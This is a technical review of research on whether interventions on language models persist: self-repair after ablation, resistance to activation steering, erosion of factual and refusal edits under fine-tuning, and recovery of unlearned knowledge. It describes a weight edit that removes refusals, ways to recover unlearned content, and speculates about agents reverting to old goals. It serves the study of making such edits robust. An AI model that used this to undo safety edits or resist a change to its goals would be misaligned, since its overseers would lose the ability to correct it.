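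If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rescaling has made up more than a third of the loss, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

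The second mechanism involves neurons in the MLP layers that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. Each MLP layer in Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, but for one ablated head, a single neuron accounted for at least a tenth of the direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. In a smaller model, the neurons that contributed most differed from prompt to prompt.

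### Ablation as a dose

In anti-erasure, the neuron was already opposing the head before the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. They varied the size of the disturbance because a single deletion cannot show whether a component switches on in response to damage or always responds in proportion to its input.

Researchers asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the asserted fact, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons that accounted for much of the true-or-false judgment. When they gave these neurons the values they would have had on the other statement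 of the pair, the right answer's lead over the wrong one shrank by between 52.7 percent (Llama) and 56.6 percent (Mistral).

Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement in front of the model, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between the two. Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

The neuron has its normal value at λ = 1 and its partner's value at λ = −1. At λ = 0, it carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

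Any ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose, though usually not one the researcher chose. If a is 3 and a′ is 1, replacing the activation with an average of 2 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which removes the neuron's signal and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, twice as hard as the partner's value would.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much other neurons and directions later in the network contributed to the right answer. They replaced each one's activation with the value it would have on the partner statement under a matching disturbance, and recorded how far the right answer's lead fell. This contribution, E, is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. For doses between 1 and −1, they found that

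E = own + γλ

Here *own* is the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a *counterweight* and one with a positive slope a *relay*.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B had an E of about −2.1 in the intact model and about +1.1 when the core's signal was fully reversed. A straight line through these two points gives an *own* of about −0.5 and a γ of about −1.6. The neuron pushes against the core in both cases, which does harm when the core favours the right answer and helps when it favours the wrong one. Someone who saw only the second case might conclude that the neuron had begun compensating for the reversal.

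Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line at three doses and then tested it at two doses in between, where the typical error was 9 percent of the direction's range. They could also predict which slopes would be steep from how well a direction's input weights lined up with the core's output weights. The models showed the same opposition before instruction training.

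These results support the view that compensation is a fixed feature of the weights. The slope is the same before and after the intervention, so the network does not need to detect or adapt to damage.

The evidence for the law is still narrow, coming mainly from one true-or-false task with the answer read from a single token. The researchers chose directions whose output was linked to words about truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. For most directions, the response levels off beyond λ = −1, and the measurements at doses in between cannot rule out a gentle curve. In GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all seven as counterweights.

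### The disagreement over renormalisation

In the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in a featured neuron's contribution. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it cannot explain why the Gemma neuron's contribution switched from opposition to support.

This figure and Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent may not conflict, because they measure shares of different things after different interventions. Deleting a component tends to shrink the residual stream, whereas replacing its signal with the opposite one doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling plays a real part when components are deleted. An edit that deletes a direction from the weights is closer to Rushing and Nanda's case, so an engineer should still check for rescaling. Researchers disagree about whether self-repair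 has a single explanation, and one true-or-false task is not enough to settle the question.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe compensation in terms of *dormant backups*, components that matter little until another component fails. They removed the three main heads that supply the name in GPT-2 Small. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their outputs from the intact network, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups did much of the repair. About 80 percent of the growth in the backups' importance remained when they held the rescaling factor fixed, which suggests rescaling played a minor part here even though the intervention was a deletion.

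The dormant-backup account and the dose law are compatible in this case. The backups already had a direct effect of 0.57 before the ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads. Under the dose law, a head with a large positive *own* and a smaller negative γ would likewise help a little in the intact network and more when the main signal weakens.

### Compensation after a change to the weights

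A lasting change to the weights can trigger the same compensation as an ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the correct name's lead shrank by only 0.54 logits. Changing a component's weights can therefore have about a third of the expected effect from the first run.

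Compensation depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation removed. In Pythia-12B, it restored only about 0.12 logits, leaving a loss of about 0.38.

Part of the difference comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, but lower it less when support for that name weakens. They lowered it by about 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so ablation had less suppression to remove. Large models still compensate. In another test on Pythia-12B, with about 0.85 logits of damage, the loss rose from 0.58 to 1.02 when the researchers stopped these heads and the backups from responding. A trial on a small model can therefore understate the same edit's effect on a large one.

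None of these experiments edited a goal, although the maze-solving network, with its redundant cheese-seeking circuits, suggests that goals can have backups too.

### Resistance to steering within an answer

Self-repair happens while a network computes a single token. A language model can also counteract an intervention over the course of an answer, because each token it generates becomes part of its input for the next.

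In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. They asked each model to explain 38 everyday and technical subjects while steering it towards an unrelated concept at every token. For each concept, they set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. They then used another language model to find explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and to score the text before and after them.

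In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, despite a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8 percent of 4,877 answers, and each of the other models did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. The measure misses any recovery that is not explicit in the answer, and five models are too few to tell whether size, design or training explains the difference.

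To find out what prompts a restart, researchers had an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B continue from the opening of a steered answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the answer. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about half of the restarts helped. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, whether or not the model can detect the steering itself.

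The text explains less of what happens after the restart. Using 447 corrected answers, the researchers compared how well the model stayed on topic under continued steering from three starting points:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

About half of the improvement comes from having on-topic text to continue from. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, some internal mechanism, or both. Internal features seem to play some part, since switching off 26 that the researchers had linked to self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while switching off random features did not lower it.

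Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate to 14.8 percent, so changing only the input can strengthen resistance. Within one conversation this can resemble tolerance, but only the accumulated text has changed, and a new conversation starts without it unless the system stores notes between sessions. McKenzie and colleagues steered models towards irrelevant subjects, and it is not yet known whether models would resist a change of goal in the same way.

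### Testing an edit for compensation

Compensation within a frozen network can weaken an edit's effect immediately, and text can weaken it during a conversation. But the network cannot grow more resistant over weeks of use, because its fixed weights carry nothing over from one run to the next. This is an inference, as none of these studies followed an edit for that long. In a brain, a permanent lesion can have different effects from a brief silencing of the same area, because the rest of the brain has time to relearn after the lesion.

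An engineer can test a frozen network for compensation before release, without waiting for compensation to develop. The first check is to compare the change in output with the edited component's direct effect. If the output changes much less, something else is making up the difference. Testing the edit at several strengths shows whether the response is gradual, and avoids relying on a single deletion whose strength may be arbitrary.

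Gong and colleagues' method can then help locate the compensation. It ablates each remaining component twice, once in the original network and once after the main components are gone, and identifies those whose importance has grown. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact network. The engineer can then hold the suspected backups at their original outputs to test whether they sustain the old behaviour, and extend the edit to them if they do.

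Tests also need to cover long conversations, including some that begin with text written in pursuit of the old goal. Such text might lead the edited model back to its former behaviour, just as a correction helped steered models return to their subject. Because compensation varies with a model's size, the engineer should run all these tests on the exact model to be released, at the numerical precision it will use.

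## Editing a network and then fine-tuning it

An edit that passes every test on a frozen network can still stop working when a developer trains the network again. Researchers have mostly studied this with factual edits, because a factual question has a definite answer and one program can change thousands of facts at once. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 configurations of language models, varying the model, the set of facts, the number of edits, the editing method and the kind of fine-tuning. They used three editing methods:

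- MEMIT calculates a change to the MLP weights of several layers that makes the network give new answers to thousands of questions.
- AlphaEdit makes a similar change but restricts it to directions that hardly affect what the network already knows.
- MEND uses a small second network, trained in advance, to turn one example of a new answer into a weight change.

After editing, the researchers applied full fine-tuning, LoRA, or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The training data were usually commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. The edited facts came from two datasets, zsRE, where an edit succeeds if the new answer is the network's most likely one, and CounterFact, where the new answer only has to be more likely than the original.

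The table gives the percentage of successful edits on zsRE when the researchers made 1,000 edits.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 98.98 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 81.22 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 10.22 |
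| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 24.36 |

LoRA fine-tuning removed almost half of AlphaEdit's successful edits in Llama 2, while full fine-tuning removed almost none of MEMIT's in GPT-J. Across all the zsRE runs, full fine-tuning removed 38 percent of the original success on average, and LoRA and DoRA just under 30 percent each. But the average for full fine-tuning combines a 4.5 percent loss in GPT-J with a 74 percent loss in Llama 2, so it is a poor predictor of the loss in any particular model.

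The LoRA results also show that an edit can fail even when the edited weights stay the same. Nearly half of the edits to Llama 2 stopped working, although LoRA leaves the model's original weights, including the edited ones, unchanged.

Larger batches of edits were more fragile. After LoRA fine-tuning, MEMIT's success on GPT-J fell from 99 to 89 percent with 100 edits and from 97 to 67 percent with 10,000. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, left success up to 14 points lower than fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

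### The edit flip ratio

A success rate can understate how many edits fine-tuning erases, because some edits that failed at first start to work afterward. One edit was meant to change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited network answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suspect that edits made in the same batch sometimes conflict, so that erasing one allows another to work.

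They therefore introduced the *edit flip ratio* (EFR), which counts only losses:

EFR = (edits that work before fine-tuning and fail after it) / (edits that work before fine-tuning)

Suppose 90 of 100 edits work before fine-tuning and 85 work afterward. The success rate has fallen by only five points, but if 15 edits stopped working and the other ten began to work, the flip ratio is 15/90, or about 17 percent.

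The highest reported ratio is 25.27 percent, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J on zsRE, followed by LoRA. This is inconsistent with the success rates reported for the same run, which fell from 89.81 to 49.97 percent, so at least 44 percent of the working edits must have failed.

On CounterFact the mismatch is in the opposite direction. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J and LoRA training, the flip ratio was 22.39 percent, but success fell by only 4.76 points from 99.10 percent. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to edits that start working after fine-tuning, but only 90 edits had failed beforehand, too few to offset more than 2,000 losses. The two measures probably apply different standards of success, which makes the published flip ratios hard to interpret, though the flip ratio is a useful measure.

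### The null-space explanation

Cheng and colleagues found AlphaEdit's edits easier to remove than MEMIT's, and they suggest the cause is AlphaEdit's main safeguard for existing knowledge. AlphaEdit adds a change Δ to a layer's weights, chosen so that Δx is close to zero whenever the input x belongs to a fact the network should keep. The edits therefore lie in the *null space* of the existing knowledge, the input directions it doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary training text doesn't use these directions either, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits without raising the training loss.

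The same reasoning could imply that the edits are safe. Training on x = 0 changed nothing in the toy network. Likewise, if the training text never used the null-space directions, training would neither protect the edits there nor change them. The explanation works only if the new text uses those directions at least slightly, or if training alters earlier layers so that the edited questions no longer produce the inputs to which the edits respond.

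The evidence for this explanation is mixed. As it predicts, full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL ruined AlphaEdit's edits and left MEMIT's intact. But in GPT-J, both kinds of edit survived full fine-tuning, and LoRA damaged them equally when there were 1,000 edits. A weakness in the null space may contribute to the losses in some models, but it cannot be the only cause, because MEMIT's edits to Llama 2 also collapsed.

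### Lost edits or a damaged model

Some of these losses may reflect general damage to the model. On CounterFact, the unedited Llama 2 preferred the new answer to the original 20 percent of the time. After editing and full fine-tuning, the score was 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice. If fine-tuning had only erased the edits and restored the old facts, the score should have returned to about 20 percent. A mix of about one-third surviving edits and two-thirds reverted ones could also produce a score of 48 percent. But the score stayed between 48 and 49 percent whether the network had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, which makes a general loss of factual knowledge more likely.

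Fine-tuning sometimes weakens the edits specifically, rather than damaging the model in general. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only some layers of Llama 2, edit success on CounterFact fell by 24 to 42 points, while accuracy on related but unedited facts rose by 6 to 8 points. The models also learned the commonsense task, and their scores rose from below 5 percent to between 65 and 81 percent.

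Measurements of the networks' activations are consistent with this. Fine-tuning shifted the activations more than editing did, across more layers and in a nearly perpendicular direction. The edits that disappeared had shifted the activations less than those that survived, although this comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind. Surviving edits also tended to have common words as their answers, such as "English" or "piano", while erased edits tended to have rarer ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi.

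### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Tracking unedited facts is a more direct way to tell whether fine-tuning has erased an edit or damaged the model more generally. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) tracks 50 edited facts and 100 unedited facts that the model already knew. It mainly uses GPT2-XL and reports similar results in Llama 3 8B.

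For most methods, they changed one fact, fine-tuned the network, tested it, and started again with the next fact. One method trains a single layer on the new answer, ROME calculates a small change to a single layer, and MALMEN uses a second network much as MEND does. They also tried MEMIT with ten edits at a time. Every edit worked at first. They then fine-tuned the networks on web text, on other factual statements, on classifying film reviews, or on following instructions, after removing any text that shared key words with the tested facts.

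Edited and unedited networks both retained about 80 percent of the pretrained facts after each of the four kinds of fine-tuning. The edited networks generally retained a smaller share of the edited facts, but the gap depended on the editing method. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts in three of the four tasks. ROME's edits survived poorly in those three tasks but better than any other method's when the fine-tuning data consisted of factual statements, which resemble the text ROME uses to make an edit. Wen and Zhang think an edit may depend on the form of the text around it, whereas a pretrained fact appears in many different wordings during training.

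A high probability right after editing did not predict a durable edit. ROME raised the average probability of the new answer above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for pretrained facts, which lasted longer. In one example, it changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2 percent after the edit, but fell to 29.7 percent after less than half an epoch (one pass through the data) of training on web text, and to 12.6 percent after less than one epoch. In the two-answer example based on Huang and colleagues' equation, such a near-certain edit would revert slowly. But in a real network, training on other text changes weights that the edited answer also depends on.

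The old answer, "Microsoft", remained unlikely after fine-tuning, and the network's top answer became "Intel". Across the 50 facts, when an edit was lost, another term of the same kind usually replaced it. Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could destroy an edit without restoring the original answer. In one example, the network's answer for where someone worked was originally "Paris", was edited to "Philadelphia", and became "London" after fine-tuning.

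### The dispute over freezing edited layers

If an edit sits in one layer, a developer might protect it by training only the others. Wen and Zhang tested this in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. They put the edit in the first layer, froze the early layers and fine-tuned only the later ones. More edits survived as they froze more layers, and when they trained only the layers after the fortieth, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. In a second test, they put the edit in layer 10 and fine-tuned five consecutive layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five layers were centred on layer 10.

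Cheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with AlphaEdit on Llama 2. With 100 edits, they report a success rate of 98 percent after fine-tuning all layers, 72 percent after fine-tuning only the layers without edits, and 66 percent after fine-tuning only the edited layers. With 1,000 edits, the figures were 90.55, 60.3 and 57.8 percent. They argue that a fact depends on many layers working together, and that training fewer layers forces a larger change in each.

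However, the two all-layer figures may belong to another model, because they are identical to the GPT2-XL scores under DoRA in the main results. The main-results scores for Llama 2 under LoRA or DoRA are 61 to 66 percent with 100 edits and 52 to 57 percent with 1,000. By those figures, leaving the edited layers out of fine-tuning preserved slightly more edits than training every layer, which largely removes the conflict with Wen and Zhang.

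The benefit would still be much smaller than in GPT2-XL, which differences between the two designs could explain. Wen and Zhang protected a single edit in one layer, while Cheng and colleagues had at least 100 edits spread over several layers. In Wen and Zhang's first test, every trained layer came after the edit, so the edited layer received the same input as before and produced the same output. Cheng and colleagues also trained layers that came before the edits, which can change the inputs the edits depend on. The amount of training probably also differed. Wen and Zhang continued each run until the network had learned the new task equally well, so runs with few trainable layers took longer, but their edits lasted better despite the extra training.

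Freezing therefore seems to help most when a developer can freeze both the edit and everything that feeds into it. But freezing limits what the network can learn, and Wen and Zhang note that a network with edits in every layer would have no layers left to train. Freezing also doesn't guarantee that the edited behaviour will last, because later layers can learn to override the edit, as the spare weight in the toy network did.

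### Where a removed concept reappears

When later training does use what an edit removed, the network can rebuild it elsewhere. Lo, Cohen and Barez studied this in an early experiment with three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2), reported in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). They trained each model to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each neuron responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero.

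In DistilBERT, this almost destroyed the ability to label names. The F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of names found, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Training on the original task, which still included place names, raised it to 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight.

Lo and colleagues looked for the neurons that now responded most strongly to place names. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of these neurons had fallen from 22 to 9 percent, while layer 4's had risen from 14 to 20 percent. They also shifted to earlier layers in DistilGPT2, and in GPT-2 they became more evenly spread. Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something related before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues caution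 that this link between a neuron's old and new roles is only a tendency.

Removing the place-name neurons from DistilGPT2 lowered its F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The selected neurons were apparently less important to that model's task than a random half of the network, so its quick recovery is weak evidence about how networks relearn a lost concept. The DistilBERT result is more convincing, but it does not establish savings, because Lo and colleagues did not compare the model's recovery with that of a similar network that had never learned place names.

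### Edits to behaviour

Glass and colleagues came closer to testing a goal edit. They changed the behavior of five language models by editing their weights, then fine-tuned all the weights. One edit made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the other made their answers shorter. To their knowledge, nobody had studied whether steering stored in the weights survives routine fine-tuning.

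They measured how much of each edit survived as

preservation = (R₀ − R₂) / (R₀ − R₁)

where R₀ is the refusal rate before the edit, R₁ the rate after it and R₂ the rate after fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate went from 0.96 to 0.01 and then back to 0.51, so preservation was 0.45/0.95, or 47 percent. For the other edit, they used the length of the answers in the same formula.

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers removed 69 percent of the refusal edit on average, but reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the network's own answers, removed only 2 percent. About one in 1,000 of the supervised examples contained a refusal, which trained the network directly on the old behaviour. The reinforcement learning data contained similar requests but no example refusals, and harmful answers only received low scores. The two methods used different data and settings, so these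 results are not a fair comparison between them. The same supervised training hardly changed refusal in unedited models, so it was restoring the behaviour in the edited ones rather than making every model refuse more.

The edit for shorter answers lasted better. Its average preservation was 73 percent after supervised training and 103 percent after reinforcement learning (a figure above 100 means that training strengthened the effect). Glass and colleagues attribute this to the data, which had few examples that directly opposed short answers. But supervised training completely removed the edit in one model, SOLAR, so opposing examples are not the only influence. The researchers did not vary the number of these examples to measure how much they matter.

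The refusal edit barely changed in the weights. If E is the edit and U the change made by later training, the share of the edit that training reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

This equals 1 if training subtracts the whole edit and 0 if it changes the weights only at right angles to the edit. The highest value across 20 runs was 0.0079. Training affected the edited direction about 2.9 times as much as a random one, but it did not restore the pattern that the edit had removed. The old behaviour must have returned through another mechanism, perhaps circuits that already existed, but Glass and colleagues did not identify it. They suspect that repeating the original edit would no longer work, and they recommend testing the model's behaviour after every round of fine-tuning.

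Further training can also weaken a disposition when the training data contains no obvious examples against it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied Qwen3-32B models that other researchers had trained, without editing the weights directly, to apply a philosophy of impermanence and behave less selfishly in test scenarios. Further training on unrelated questions, with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself, removed up to 88 percent of the effect. It removed at most 39 percent in a model that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy, though each figure comes from a single run.

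### From facts to goals

None of these experiments edited an agent to pursue a new goal and then trained it further, so how long such an edit would last can only be inferred. Editing methods can change more than facts, though. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) used them to change the moral choices of AI agents, and some edits affected decisions well outside the edited scenarios.

Training involves an agent's goal more often than it involves any one fact. A network that is learning to answer commonsense questions rarely has to name the developer of Windows Mobile, so it forgets an edit to that fact only as a side effect. An agent acts on its goal in almost every episode of training, so later training should affect a goal edit more strongly. Rewarding the old goal could undo the edit faster than training on unrelated text erases an edited fact, while rewarding the new goal would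 keep reinforcing the edit.

The behaviour that replaces a lost edit may also depend on the training data. Models that lost edited facts gave related but wrong answers when nothing in the data favoured the original, while refusal returned when the data included refusals. By analogy, unrelated training could leave an agent pursuing neither the old goal nor the new one, which testing only for the old goal would miss.

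## Removing knowledge and then retraining

Machine unlearning is training that aims to remove specific content from a network, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted book, while leaving its other abilities alone. Ideally, the network ends up behaving as if it had never seen the content. This is a stricter standard than editing a fact, which only requires a new answer. Researchers can test for it in three steps:

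1. Train the network to stop producing the content (the *forget set*), often alongside material it should keep (the *retain set*).
2. Train it further on data that do not contain the removed items.
3. Measure how much of the removed content returns, and compare this with a control network that never learned the content but had the same further training.

The control matters because further training can teach a network things it never knew. Suppose that after step 2 the unlearned network correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about the removed content, and the control answers 15. The control could only have got its 15 by guessing or from hints in the new data, so about 45 of the unlearned network's 60 correct answers probably depend on something that unlearning left behind. If both networks answered 60, the unlearned network's score would look like ordinary learning.

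Even a network that never learned something can seem to recover it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers trained without one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Accuracy on the missing class started at zero. One relearning method raised it to between 19.6 and 89.4 percent, and another to between 1 and 39.8 percent.

Other tests return the removed items to the training data and measure savings by comparing the unlearned network with the control. *UNO* (2025) makes this comparison for image generators after 50 training steps on 20 examples. Networks that had unlearned a handwritten digit then produced it less often than the control, but networks that had unlearned a category of faces produced those faces more often. Their behaviour right after unlearning was not enough to predict this difference.

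### Harmless data that restores removed content

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases from 2024. Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After they trained it on general descriptions of the characters, it reproduced the passage. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn answers to business questions and found that training on other subjects, such as chemistry, could restore those answers. Researchers call this *benign relearning* because the new data does not contain the removed content.

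*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reported that more of the removed content returned when the new data overlapped more with it, but most of this advantage disappeared when Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of training steps and recorded the best score. They found that the datasets in the original comparison differed in size, so some models received more training updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. In the Harry Potter test, mock-Latin filler text brought back about as much as descriptions of Harry Potter.

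Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They measure the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Cat" and "cut" differ by one edit in three characters, so their similarity is 0.67.

They tested the idea on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers on 200 invented authors. They took a Llama 2 7B model that had learned about all 200, made it unlearn ten of them, and checked whether it could still give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. They then trained it on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and had an average similarity of 0.2349 to the removed questions. The other contained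 questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the removed questions, and had a similarity of 0.4513.

Under all three unlearning methods, retraining on the same kind of question restored more names than retraining on questions about the same authors, even though the latter mentioned the authors' names and a model could in principle have learned them from there. After 50 steps of unlearning with one method, retraining on the same authors restored no names, while retraining on the same kind of question restored some within a few steps. The method that suppressed the names fastest was also especially easy to reverse.

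The names probably returned because unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the name that followed. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the removed names came back with it. Yoon and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions to be unlearned in many different ways, which lowered their similarity to the second dataset from 0.4513 to 0.2241. After 50 steps of unlearning on these varied questions, no names returned. The rewriting also did less damage to what the model was supposed to keep, with a combined score on the other authors of 0.31 instead of 0.16. Huang and colleagues likewise found that safety training lasted longer when it used varied answers.

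A goal edit could fail in the same way if it suppressed the setting in which a goal usually appears but left the goal largely intact. Later training in a similar setting, even towards another goal, might then restore the old goal.

Some unlearned models relearn less easily. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers removed facts on five topics from a model and then retrained it on two of them. The model recovered fairly little on the other three topics, answering 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that a newer method, JensUn++, showed no benign relearning in a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

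### Recovery without retraining

If unlearning only suppresses knowledge, the knowledge should sometimes be recoverable without any training. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four more languages and varied the languages in which a model learned, unlearned and answered questions. A Qwen model that had learned the TOFU facts in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions. Unlearning them in Turkish lowered the score to 4, but unlearning them in English lowered it only to 44.

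Unlearning left the models' early layers, where different languages share a representation, largely unchanged. It acted mainly on later layers, which turn that representation into words. The researchers computed a steering direction from the difference between a model's activations before and after unlearning. Steering along it recovered about 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in a Gemma model. Each test unlearned 40 facts about two authors, and a single direction could hardly supply that many answers, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

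Their main unlearning method trained the models to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer, so suppression is perhaps to be expected. They also tested two methods that lower the probability of the correct answer.

### Deleting half the rules of a grammar

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how long suppressed knowledge survives, using an artificial grammar whose rules were all known. Each sequence starts from one symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of these expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. In the main experiment, there were 24 kinds of symbol at each level, and each could expand into any of six pairs, which work like synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol one level up.

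The researchers trained a small transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next symbol in these sequences. After a million steps, they deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol at every level, which left only one in 32,768 of the possible sequences. They then continued training on sequences from the reduced grammar for up to ten million steps. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the training sequences, but the training did not explicitly penalise them.

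They tracked the deleted rules in three ways:

- how often the network used them when it generated sequences;
- whether it represented a deleted pair in the same way as the surviving pairs with the same meaning, which they scored close to 1 if it did;
- whether it could interpret deleted rules at the start of a sequence well enough to predict an ending that followed the surviving rules.

The deleted rules' share of the network's output soon fell from half to nearly zero. But its representations of the rules remained intact for orders of magnitude longer, and the network could still use these representations to predict what came next. Much later, the representations changed and the predictions got worse at about the same time.

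When Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence, which included deleted rules, the network still generated nearly all of the second half with surviving rules. A network can therefore retain everything it needs to interpret the old style even when a prompt in that style does not bring the old behaviour back.

Higher-level rules took longer to suppress because each has a weaker influence on any single symbol. The time grew roughly as 3^(ℓ/2), where 3 is the number of surviving expansions and ℓ is the level, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. A simple linear model explains this relationship at the lowest level, but Luo and colleagues consider explaining it at higher levels an open problem.

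### The learning rate and its square

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of weight change. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that changes each weight by an amount close to the learning rate η, almost regardless of the size of the error. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random, many of the steps cancel out and the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

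consistent push: t ≈ d / η

random drift: t ≈ d² / η²

The researchers trained networks at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The time to suppress the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, so halving the rate should double that time. The time to lose the representations was proportional to 1/η², so halving the rate should quadruple it. This suggests that training directly suppresses the behaviour, while the representations are lost gradually through accumulated noise.

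Two further tests support this explanation. First, the researchers changed the training so that it stopped lowering a symbol's probability once that probability was very low. Suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Second, they added a pull towards the original weights. This delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it, while the deleted rules stayed suppressed. Strong enough weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, sped up the loss of the representations.

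Over very long training, random drift could wear away both the remains of an old goal and an edit if the data do not exercise them. This may be part of why models lose edited facts without recovering the original ones, although Cheng and colleagues and Wen and Zhang trained their models for much shorter periods.

### Relearning the deleted rules

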